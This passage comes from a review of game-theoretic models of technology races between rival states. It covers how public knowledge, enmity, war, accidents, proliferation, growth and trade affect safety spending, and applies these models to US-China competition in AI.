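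Public knowledge therefore has two opposite effects, and which is stronger depends on m. In one simulation, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when m was below about 6 and more dangerous above that. The race was safest when the states didn't even know their own capabilities, because neither could tell whether cutting corners would help.

The risk also rises if the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Each state then pays for all of its own safety but controls only part of the danger. If both states' safety affects the risk equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability, they spend 45% less on safety than they would if only the winner's safety mattered (unless they were already as safe as possible).

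Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical examples, but these are weaker than the mathematics. They say the launch of Sputnik showed the United States that it was in a close race and made it hurry, whereas South Africa avoided a race by building nuclear weapons in secret. Both examples are about speed, and neither shows that a government gave up safety because it knew more about its rival. They also date the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak to 1982, but it happened in 1979.

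The model is still relevant to AI, because developers and independent testers publish scores that show roughly how close the best American and Chinese systems are. If a lead of a few months could decide a war, knowing how close the race is might encourage both countries to cut corners on safety. If AI's military value comes slowly, as AI spreads through industry, m is low and openness should make the race safer. Sarah Kreps also argues that long uncertainty about a rival's AI is more dangerous than a fast, open race, while Miles Brundage replies that speed leads developers to neglect safety.

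### War, accidents and proliferation

The race models mostly combine everything that could go wrong into a single disaster. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* separates the ways rivalry could lead to disaster. It examines seven effects and groups them under war, accidents and proliferation (the spread of dangerous technology to other states or groups). This makes it clearer what a government could do, because a telephone hotline might prevent a war but would not stop a laboratory leak.

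Rivalry can raise the risk of war even without new weapons. Stafford and colleagues describe how President Eisenhower allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew this made an unintended nuclear war more likely. He accepted the risk so that the commanders could respond quickly even if they lost contact with Washington. An AI system that wrongly warned of an attack could create similar pressure, with less time to notice the mistake.

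Accidents don't require a hostile decision. In the 1940s Edward Teller and other American physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but some remained uneasy until the first test in 1945. The government went ahead partly because it had feared a German bomb, though Germany had surrendered by then. Ordinary haste has also killed many people. More than 15,000 died in flying accidents on American soil during the Second World War, as the US military rapidly changed its aircraft.

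Weapons can also spread when their owners lose control of them. Criminals have stolen and used hacking tools developed by the US government. Such tools are ready to use once stolen, whereas someone who steals a warhead's design still needs plutonium. A stolen AI model is also ready to use, although running a large one takes many chips.

Founders Pledge expects stronger competition to increase most of these risks, but says the size of the effects, and sometimes even their direction, is very uncertain. Secrecy, for example, can keep a weapon away from terrorists but hide bad safety practices, as it did in the Soviet biological weapons programme. Nuclear deterrence can make war less likely but far more destructive if it happens. The framework is a useful list of things to look for, but it can't show whether slower growth would make up for the added danger.

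### Putting growth and trade into a race

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model and Jones's model include growth but no rival or trade. Stafford and colleagues, like Katzke and Futerman, include a rival but leave out growth and trade. Emery-Xu and colleagues let a country's capability depend on the size of its economy but hold that size fixed during the race. Mayer and colleagues' model of trade and war includes trade and a rival but no race for a new technology. Of these elements, Richardson's arms race model includes only a rival.

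In the worked example, slower growth could make a race more likely even before anyone raises a research budget, if it reduced the value of winning and losing by the same amount. Suppose it took 20 from each, so that winning was worth 80 and losing 20. A state could then gain by racing against a careful rival if the risk of disaster was below 30%, instead of 24%, because it would have less to lose. A slowdown that reduced both values by the same percentage would change nothing, because racing and taking care would lose value equally.

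Trade could matter more, because it affects what happens to the loser. A country that trades with the winner can buy some of the new products and learn from them, and decoupling would take that away. If this cut the value of losing from 40 to 20, each state would do better by racing whatever its rival did, even at the highest risks in the table, where both would otherwise take care. If the rival took care, a state would expect 58.8 from racing and 57 from taking care. If the rival raced, it would expect 30 from racing and 25.2 from taking care.

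But trade could also make losing worse. If the loser depended on the winner for food, fuel or chips, the winner could threaten to cut off supplies, so both states would have more reason to race.
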